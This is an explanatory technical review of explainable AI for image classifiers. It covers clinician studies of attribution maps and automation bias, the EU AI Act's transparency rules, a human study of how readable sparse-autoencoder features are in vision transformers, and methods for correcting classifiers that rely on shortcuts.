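The same review finds explanations by examples and concepts more promising than attribution maps, but the evidence is limited. In its strongest study of examples, participants saw images altered to change the classifier's answer. These images worked better than maps from LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, but the 118 participants were not medical experts. In prostate MRI, radiologists rated attribution maps poorly in a study with only ten participants and concept explanations well in another with only seven, but the two studies differed in design.

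### Expertise

Less experienced clinicians tend to gain more from explanations. In an earlier study by Gaube's team, annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved the performance of internal medicine and emergency physicians but helped radiologists only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*.

Less experienced clinicians can also lose more accuracy when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with unexplained suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

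Jabbour's participants regularly treated respiratory failure, but they were not radiologists. Radiologists might have understood more quickly that a map was highlighting bone. The study did not test whether that would have been enough to keep the biased model from misleading them.

### Whether the model is right

Jin and colleagues' first theorem implies that if an explanation makes people accept more of a model's answers, both right and wrong, it helps only when the model is more accurate than those people. The same map can therefore look useful or dangerous depending on the cases the researchers choose.

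In the head CT study, the AI was right in 80% of cases, and rejecting its correct advice did more damage than accepting its incorrect advice. Jabbour's biased model was wrong for whole groups of patients, so trusting it led to errors. The two results are compatible, but only Jabbour's study tested explanations as a safeguard.

Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong answers. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In the two studies that found an improvement, clinicians had to weigh alternatives. One showed them similar earlier cases, and the other gave them arguments for and against a diagnosis. These two studies had 16 and 10 participants.

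### Withholding doubtful predictions

Another way to protect clinicians is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases but no attribution maps. When the model was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions.

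Other clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians more often failed to treat a disease that the patient had. They apparently did not read the message as neutral, although they had confirmed beforehand that it gave no information about the patient. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A hospital would have to rely on an imperfect signal, such as the model's confidence.

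### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately, but the Act does not require attribution maps or any other specific form of explanation. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override their output. Jabbour's results suggest that adding a map to a prediction is not enough to achieve this.

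An image classifier is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of another regulated product, that needs an independent assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes certain kinds of biometric identification and emotion recognition. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with systems on that list. This right generally does not cover a diagnostic classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

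As passed in 2024, the Act applies the requirements for high-risk systems to the uses in Annex III from August 2026, and to regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

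## An experiment on whether people can read the features of newer vision models

The maps that the clinicians saw showed which parts of an image a model used. Concept-based explanations also try to show what the model detected there, but they work only if its features correspond to something that people recognise. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether people could read the features of six vision transformers, using about 13,400 responses from 377 people. All four of the newer, general-purpose models were harder to read than a conventionally trained model of the same size.

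Researchers have mostly compared explanation methods rather than the models those methods explain. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue for shifting the focus to the models, because it is still unclear whether models are becoming easier to understand.

Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, large networks that engineers reuse for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures paired with text. ViT-S is smaller than the other five. The team gave each model a simple head that assigns ImageNet labels and left the rest of the network unchanged.

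### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, like the watermark filter that also detected a puma's whiskers. The usual explanation is superposition. If a network represents more patterns than it has neurons, it has to represent them with combinations of neurons, so each neuron helps represent several patterns.

Suppose a network has two neurons and represents three patterns. A mane produces the activations (1, 0), a wheel produces (0, 1), and grass produces (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to manes and grass, and the second to wheels and grass. The pictures that activate the first neuron would show horses and empty lawns, with no obvious common pattern, even though each pattern has its own direction in the activations.

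*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested with 481 people whether such directions are easier to read than neurons. For two convolutional networks, people recognised the common pattern in a set of pictures more reliably when the pictures illustrated a learned direction rather than a neuron, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. The team found these directions with CRAFT's matrix factorisation, so the result supports the general idea but does not test sparse autoencoders, which they later used for the six transformers.

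### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy the activations of another network using only a few of its own features at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who worked on language models, give the standard version:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

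Here $x$ is the list of activations, $z$ contains the strengths of the autoencoder's features, and $\hat{x}$ is the copy. The tables $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what the autoencoder learns, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the error of the copy. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. This penalty also shrinks the strengths that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem with the TopK rule, which keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero:

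$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

In the example with two neurons, suppose the autoencoder has learned one feature for each pattern, with offsets of zero and $K = 1$. For a picture of grass, the mane feature scores 0.6, the wheel feature 0.8, and the grass feature $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. TopK keeps only the grass feature, so the copy is (0.6, 0.8), which matches the original exactly. The pictures that activate this feature would now all show grass.

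Colin and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder for each model on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Each autoencoder processed one patch at a time and could use 38 of its 7,680 features per patch. The autoencoder for ViT-S had 3,840 features. In each case, this was ten times the number of activations the model has for a patch. The training rewards accurate copies of these activations made from few features. Researchers hope that such features will also make sense to people, but the training objective does not include this.

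### The two-choice test and its flaw

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that later researchers built on. Participants saw images that activated a feature map strongly and others that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, and 82% when the examples were synthetic images optimised to activate the feature map. Without examples, they did little better than guessing. Experts on convolutional networks did no better than other participants.

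*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to compare nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 neurons. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. None of the newer networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. These tests used the photographs with the most extreme activations. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme ones for two networks, people did much worse.

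Colin and colleagues suspected that people could pass this test by elimination. If the weakly activating examples show corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, people can pick the other without knowing what the neuron detects. To check, they replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the neuron's ranking, which give almost no information about what it detects. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

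In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the ranking, with ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its own. However, ResNet-50 had less room to improve, and if you instead divide each gain by the largest possible gain, the two networks are practically tied at 57%. The control shows that the old scores are not comparable between networks, but it doesn't establish that the transformer is easier to read.

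### Pointing at a feature and describing it

The new experiment replaced the choice between two pictures with two tasks that people cannot solve by elimination. The team took one ImageNet photograph from each of 559 broad categories and found the three features that contributed most to each model's label for it. They measured the contributions with gradient-times-input and left out features that responded to more than 10% of all patches. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features. In a pilot, testing more features had given steadier results for a model than testing each feature repeatedly.

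Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that all strongly activated the feature, with a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, the method that hides random parts of a picture. In the first task, people clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. The instructions warned them that the feature might have nothing to do with the main object.

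In other trials of the second task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team used a version of CLIP to measure how well each description matched small crops of the nine photographs, taken where the feature responded most. Using crops gives people credit for writing "stingray's bulging eyes" rather than just "stingray". For comparison, a description paired with crops of a different feature scores about 0.19 on average. The team also used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

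### Scoring one click

The score for a click depends on how bright the RISE heatmap of the new photograph is at that point. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that are no brighter than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share that are no brighter than the average. Then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

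A click scores 1 on the brightest pixel, 0.5 on a pixel of average brightness, and close to 0 on the darkest.

Suppose a feature responds to a small part of the picture, and 80% of the pixels are no brighter than the average. Someone clicks on a pixel that is at least as bright as 95% of the picture. The score is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.95 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.875.$$

For a more diffuse feature with $p_\mu = 0.5$, the same 95% would score 0.95. The correction therefore makes a high score harder to reach when the bright region is small.

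Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicks average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.5 for the diffuse feature and only 0.35 for the concentrated one. This lower chance level puts models with concentrated features at a disadvantage, so it cannot explain why those models did well. A bigger gap is that the team did not repeat their own control for this task. People who saw no useful examples might still do better than random by clicking on the most prominent object.

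### Results for the six models

The scores for clicks and descriptions are medians. The click scores are percentages.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Match between description and crops | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
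| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on all three measures of readability. Participants were most confident with DINOv2, although it came last for clicks and agreement and second to last for the match with the crops. The differences in confidence are small, but Achtibat and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in their test with the black border.

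The difference between CLIP and DINOv2 also fits earlier work. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that CLIP's features are more abstract and hold across visual styles, while DINOv2's are narrower and tied to particular styles.

The evidence against foundation models in general is weaker than it looks in the table, because ViT-B is the only conventionally trained model of the same size, and ViT-S had almost the same click score as CLIP and DINOv3. The conventional models may also have had an advantage, because they were trained to assign labels and the team chose the features that mattered most for ImageNet labels. Features that distinguish labelled objects may be easier to point at and name than features used for other tasks.

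### Dependence on heatmaps and autoencoders

A RISE heatmap estimates where a feature responds. If the estimate is wrong, someone who understands the feature can lose points for a correct click. Colin and colleagues therefore rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from HSIC, another method that works by altering the picture.

| Click score | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
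| RISE | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| HSIC | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |

The team concludes that the broad order is the same. ViT-B is still first, and DINOv2 and SigLIP are still the lowest two. But ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP are therefore more certain than those of DINOv3 and CLIP.

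The team used CLIP to score how well descriptions matched crops, but CLIP was also one of the models under test, so they repeated the scoring with six other networks trained on images and text. Among the five models of equal size, ViT-B always ranked first and SigLIP last, even when a SigLIP model did the scoring.

When the team trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, it recovered 84% of DINOv2's features but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's. Many of the features that people judged therefore depended partly on the training run. Limiting the analysis to the features that reappeared changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points, and the conventional models still scored higher. The autoencoders captured 80% of the variation in DINOv2's activations and 90% in SigLIP's, compared with 72% in ViT-B's, so poor reconstruction does not explain the newer models'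 low scores either.

These checks do not show that the autoencoders found the most readable features each model has. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure that could show this in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In their test, a language model reads captions of the patches that activate a feature, guesses the concept, and uses the guess to predict the feature's activations on other patches. They checked this test in a user study. The standard measures of autoencoder quality, such as the accuracy of the copy and the number of active features, did not correlate with this test or with one another. A low score for a model could therefore reflect a badly suited autoencoder.

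### What went with readability

Colin and colleagues next looked for properties that the more readable models had in common. One was locality, the extent to which a feature responds to a small part of the picture. They measured it for a heatmap $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ pixels:

$$H(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_1 / \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The numerator compares the sum of the pixel values, $\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_1$, with the square root of the sum of their squares, $\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_2$. In a map of four pixels, $H$ is 1 if only one pixel is bright, 0.59 if two are equally bright, and 0 if all four are. The measure does not depend on whether the bright pixels are next to each other.

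They also compared the models with people's judgements of similarity, in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Coarse judgements involve very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, while fine ones involve similar things, such as two species of butterfly. The table gives the correlations across the six models, with the names of the collections of judgements in brackets.

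| | Clicks | Match with crops | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine similarity (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Looking where people look | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
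| Outlining objects and regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling which patches belong to one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

Only the correlations for locality and for coarse similarity on THINGS are statistically significant. Colin and colleagues suggest that a concentrated response gives people something definite to look at, while a diffuse one makes them guess what the bright regions have in common. They also think people more easily understand features that follow the broad categories they use themselves. It apparently matters less whether a model uses the same parts of an image as people do, because it may still detect something there that makes no sense to them.

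### How much six models can show

With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant, so the experiment would probably miss a moderately strong relationship. This matters most for the claim that there is no trade-off between readability and performance. All six correlations with ImageNet accuracy and with outlining objects are negative, and one reaches −0.77, so a trade-off is possible but not established.

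The result for coarse similarity is also fragile. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes the figures as rank correlations, which use only the order of the models. Colin, Oliver and Serre list the scores for each model in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*. For clicks, these scores give an ordinary correlation of 0.84 but a rank correlation of 0.77, which is not significant for six models.

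Locality has the strongest support, but the evidence is not fully independent, because RISE heatmaps determined both the locality of each model and the click scores, and participants also saw the heatmaps. Agreement between descriptions is scored without heatmaps, and its correlation with locality is still 0.82. However, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a neuron's response was and how well people could read it. Both results can be true, since theirs concerns differences between neurons and the other concerns averages for whole models. Locality may also be correlated with another property that makes a model readable.

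Colin and colleagues tested only the last layer of each model. Zimmermann and colleagues found that later layers were easier to read than earlier ones in two CLIP models, but found no clear pattern in most of the other models. The models might therefore rank differently if earlier layers were tested. All but one of the models were also the same size, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Colin and colleagues wrote that locality and coarse similarity "can" close the gap between foundation models and conventional ones. In the revised version, they more cautiously changed "can" to "might".

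### A model changed to match human judgements

Changing a model and seeing whether people can read its features more easily is a better test than comparing existing models. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the clicking task with 119 people to compare DINOv2 with a version trained further on fine-grained similarity judgements from NIGHTS.

| | Agreement with NIGHTS | Click score | ImageNet accuracy |
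|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 71.2 | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.1 | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 after further training | 95.5% | 86.8 | 77.0% |

The further training made DINOv2 about as readable as ViT-B had been in the larger experiment. Fine similarity can therefore affect readability, even though the two did not correlate across the six models. Those models all agreed with NIGHTS 83.5% to 87.8% of the time, which left little variation to compare.

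The training also made the features more local, which may be why it helped, rather than because the model judged similarity more as people do. DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features, had a higher click score than DINOv2, but in this experiment the difference was not significant. The retrained model also lost seven points of accuracy. Colin and colleagues think this happened because its features use less of the surrounding scene.

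## Correcting classifiers through their explanations

When an explanation shows that a classifier relies on a copyright tag, its developers can try to remove that reliance. The simplest way is to delete the tagged pictures and retrain the classifier. But Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that this discards useful evidence, because a tagged picture of a horse still shows a horse. Retraining a large network can also be very expensive. Researchers have therefore developed methods that correct a classifier without discarding pictures, often after it has been trained.

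In 2026, Delzer and Bender compared three correction methods that use explanations with two that do not. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and the most consistent was one that adds edited pictures to the training data.

### Penalising the use of marked regions

An early method for neural networks, which Delzer and Bender describe but did not test, uses regions that people have marked as irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the usual training objective:

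$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \lambda_1 \underbrace{\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here $x_{nd}$ is pixel $d$ of picture $n$, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of label $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where someone has marked the pixel as irrelevant. The middle term grows when a small change to a marked pixel would change the predictions, so training pushes the network to ignore those pixels. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

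The toy horse classifier's score is $3 \times \text{tag} + 1 \times \text{mane}$. If the penalty used this score instead of log probabilities, marking the tag as irrelevant would add $3^2 = 9$ to the penalty, while the mane would add nothing. Training could remove the penalty by reducing the tag's weight to 0.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same network's accuracy on normal digits.

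They also proposed a version for when nobody can say which regions are irrelevant. It trains one network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, and trains another network that has to avoid them. An expert then chooses among the resulting networks. On the digits, the second network already ignored the squares.

Marking pixels does not work for every shortcut. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) found in *From Hope to Safety* that the penalty reduced reliance on a timestamp or a collar, judging by the attribution maps, but tended to fail when the shortcut was the whole picture's brightness. There was no region to mark, and the maps shifted to arbitrary features.

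### Removing a direction from the activations

A shortcut without a location can still have a direction in the network's activations. To find it, researchers label some pictures by whether they contain the shortcut and compare the activations $a$:

$$v \propto \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)}$$

The label $q$ is 1 for pictures with the shortcut and 0 for the others, so $v$ points from the average activations without the shortcut to the average with it. If the two activations in the toy classifier are the strengths of the tag and the mane, a tagged horse is (1, 1) and an untagged horse is (0, 1). The difference is (1, 0), the direction of the tag alone.

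Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC, gives every picture the same value along this direction:

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

Here $v$ has length 1, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $z$ is the average activation of pictures without the shortcut. The first term removes whatever the picture has along $v$, and the second puts back the normal amount. With $v = (1, 0)$ and $z = (0, 1)$, the formula sets the tag's strength to 0 and leaves the mane unchanged:

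| Picture | Before | Horse score | After | Horse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged horse | (1, 1) | 4 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Untagged horse | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Tagged car | (1, 0) | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Untagged car | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The classifier answered "horse" at a score of 2 or more, so it got the untagged horse and the tagged car wrong. After the projection, horses score 1 and cars score 0, so no picture reaches 2. The classifier needs a lower threshold, which it can learn if engineers briefly retrain the layers after the projection.

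The direction has to represent only the tag. If someone compared tagged horses with untagged cars, the difference would be (1, 1), which mixes the tag with the mane. Removing that direction would make a tagged horse and an untagged car identical, and retraining could not separate them. Researchers therefore compare tagged and untagged pictures of the same class.

Dreyer and colleagues checked estimated directions by adding a shortcut to pictures and measuring how the activations changed. The direction from the covariance formula agreed with the average change by more than 90%. Directions from several common alternatives, which train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of pictures, agreed by less than 60%. Yet for all three planted shortcuts, attribution maps of the estimated directions looked equally sensible.

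The same team's method, Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), leaves the activations alone and trains the later layers to ignore the direction. It adds the penalty

$$L_{RR} = \big(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $f(a)$ is the score that the later layers compute from the activations. For the toy classifier, the gradient is (3, 1), so the penalty is again 9. Unlike the projection, the penalty can apply to a single label. This is useful when a pattern is a shortcut for one label and proper evidence for another.

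### Adding edited pictures

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) began with a classifier of ovarian follicles in microscope images of rat tissue. Toxicologists count these follicles to test chemicals. A follicle is "primordial" if it has one layer of granulosa cells and "growing" if it has more. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) found that attribution maps did not highlight these layers, but the researchers could not tell from the maps what the classifier used instead.

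They then generated counterfactuals, which are pictures edited just enough to change the classifier's answer. The edits that turned a primordial follicle into a growing one made it larger. The classifier had learned to use size because growing follicles are usually larger.

CFKD uses such pictures to correct the classifier:

1. Edit each picture until the classifier gives it the other label.
2. Have a teacher, such as a human expert, judge whether the edited picture really belongs to the new class.
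3. If it does not, add it to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier.

The easiest way to make the toy classifier label an untagged car as a "horse" is to add a tag to the picture. The teacher sees that the picture still shows a car, and the method adds it to the training data as a car. After enough such pictures, the tag no longer predicts the label. The method works even if the original data contain no tagged cars, whereas P-ClArC and RR-ClArC need at least one class with both tagged and untagged pictures.

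Feedback accuracy, the share of edited pictures that the teacher accepts, indicates whether the correction is working. In one of the 2023 experiments, it rose along with accuracy on unbiased test pictures, while accuracy on the biased validation pictures fell.

### Correction without explanations

The two rival methods divide the training pictures into groups by label and shortcut, such as tagged horses, untagged horses, tagged cars and untagged cars. Normal training minimises the average error, so a network can do well while getting the few tagged cars wrong. Group Distributionally Robust Optimization, or Group DRO, minimises the error of the worst group instead:

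$$\min_\theta \max_g \Big( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big)$$

$L_g$ is the average error in group $g$, and $n_g$ is the number of pictures in it. The added term gives small groups more weight. With $C = 1$, the term is 0.35 for a group of 8 pictures and 0.05 for a group of 392. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups and gradually raises the weight of those with large errors.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has already learned the right features but gives too much weight to the shortcut. It therefore retrains only the last layer, using a small set with the same number of pictures from each group.

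Neither method needs an explanation to correct the classifier. But someone still has to know which pictures contain the shortcut, and explanations are one way to find out.

### The comparison

Delzer and Bender used five collections of pictures, each with two classes:

| Collection | Intended evidence | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
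| Smiling | Facial expression | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond | Hair colour | Sex of the person |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Layers of granulosa cells | Size of the follicle |

The shortcuts in Squares and Smiling were planted. For Blond and Camelyon17, pictures were selected to strengthen a link with a real feature. The follicle data were used unchanged.

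For each of the first four collections, the researchers made two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the shortcut and 98% of the other did not. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the shortcut but only 2% of the other did. The smallest groups therefore had 8 pictures for training and 2 for validation. The researchers wanted to imitate medical research, where data are often scarce.

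They trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, on each version and applied every method to the same faulty network. The main measure was average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network was right on 97.5% of the validation pictures, but its average group accuracy on the test pictures was 51.1%, about the same as guessing. With correct information about which pictures had the shortcut, the results were:

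| | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
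| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

An explanation-based method came first in eight of the nine tests, and CFKD came first in six. The exception was asymmetric Camelyon17, where CFKD did not improve the average and lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. RR-ClArC also failed there. P-ClArC improved the network in every test, but by less than two points on both versions of Blond.

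DFR did little for Squares and made asymmetric Smiling slightly worse. These two tests put it at a disadvantage, because its inventors recommend retraining on pictures the network has not seen, and Delzer and Bender had none to spare. They reused 32 training pictures, which the network usually classified perfectly already, so it had almost no errors to learn from. For the follicles, they had 372 pictures for this step, and DFR came within 1.2 points of CFKD. Group DRO had a similar problem because the network had already memorised the few pictures in the smallest groups.

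### How far to trust the ranking

The comparison is not independent evidence for CFKD. Delzer and Bender co-wrote *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), which presents a fuller version of the method. It reports the same CFKD results for the four symmetric collections and the follicles as the later comparison.

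CFKD also had an unusually good teacher, a second network trained on data without the shortcut. As the 2023 paper acknowledges, anyone who had such data should train the classifier on them directly. The other methods had the advantage of perfect group labels, which CFKD does not use. A human teacher might not do as well as the network. In a test on Squares with a weaker shortcut, a human teacher improved the classifier, but less than the network did. A teacher that answered at random left the classifier guessing at chance level, so the benefit came from the teacher's judgement and not just from the additional pictures.

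The method that edits the pictures matters even more. Delzer and Bender used one called SCE. When Bender and colleagues replaced it with three older methods in 2025, the results for the symmetric versions were:

| | Uncorrected | SCE | FastDiME | DiME | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 94.5 | 88.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.6 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 79.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 55.3 |

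All four methods helped with Smiling, but only SCE helped with all three collections. ACE, which is unrelated to the concept method of the same name, left two of the classifiers unchanged. Some of these methods favour edits to small parts of a picture, so they can miss a shortcut such as the background.

Chance also affected the other methods. With only two validation pictures in a group, one picture changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average across groups by 12.5. Delzer and Bender tried many settings for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC and kept whichever did best on the validation pictures. For the follicles, this selected a P-ClArC network that scored 76.6% on the test, although another way of estimating the direction would have given 81.1%.

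### Finding the groups without being told

In practice, nobody hands an engineer a list of the pictures that contain a shortcut. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, the method that groups similar attribution maps. They could get usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The averages for those five were:

| | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
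|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 63.7 | 85.0 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 71.0 | 69.6 |
| SpRAy labels | 63.7 | 85.0 | 75.8 | 74.3 | 70.2 | 65.7 |

CFKD's result is the same in both rows because it needs no group labels. RR-ClArC's result varied the most. On the follicles, it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network. On symmetric Squares, it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, but the gain was probably luck because SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones.

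SpRAy found the bright and dark backgrounds in Squares almost perfectly. In symmetric Smiling, however, it put 30 pictures of unsmiling people in the group with an opaque watermark, and only 6 of them belonged there. It also found patterns that the researchers were not looking for. In Camelyon17, it separated some pictures by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and in Blond it grouped people by the colour of the background. These may have been real shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to test this.

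### Whether the classifier changes or only its map

Training a network to produce better explanations might change the explanations without stopping the network from relying on a shortcut. Anders and colleagues cite work in which researchers manipulated a model to produce arbitrary attribution maps while its predictions stayed the same. They conclude that penalties on explanations cannot guarantee that a network stops using a shortcut.

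A small change to the toy classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the tag adds 3 points when its strength is above one half, and nothing otherwise. At a strength of 0 or 1, a slight change to the tag has no effect, so the gradient and the penalty are both 0. But removing the tag lowers the score by 3.

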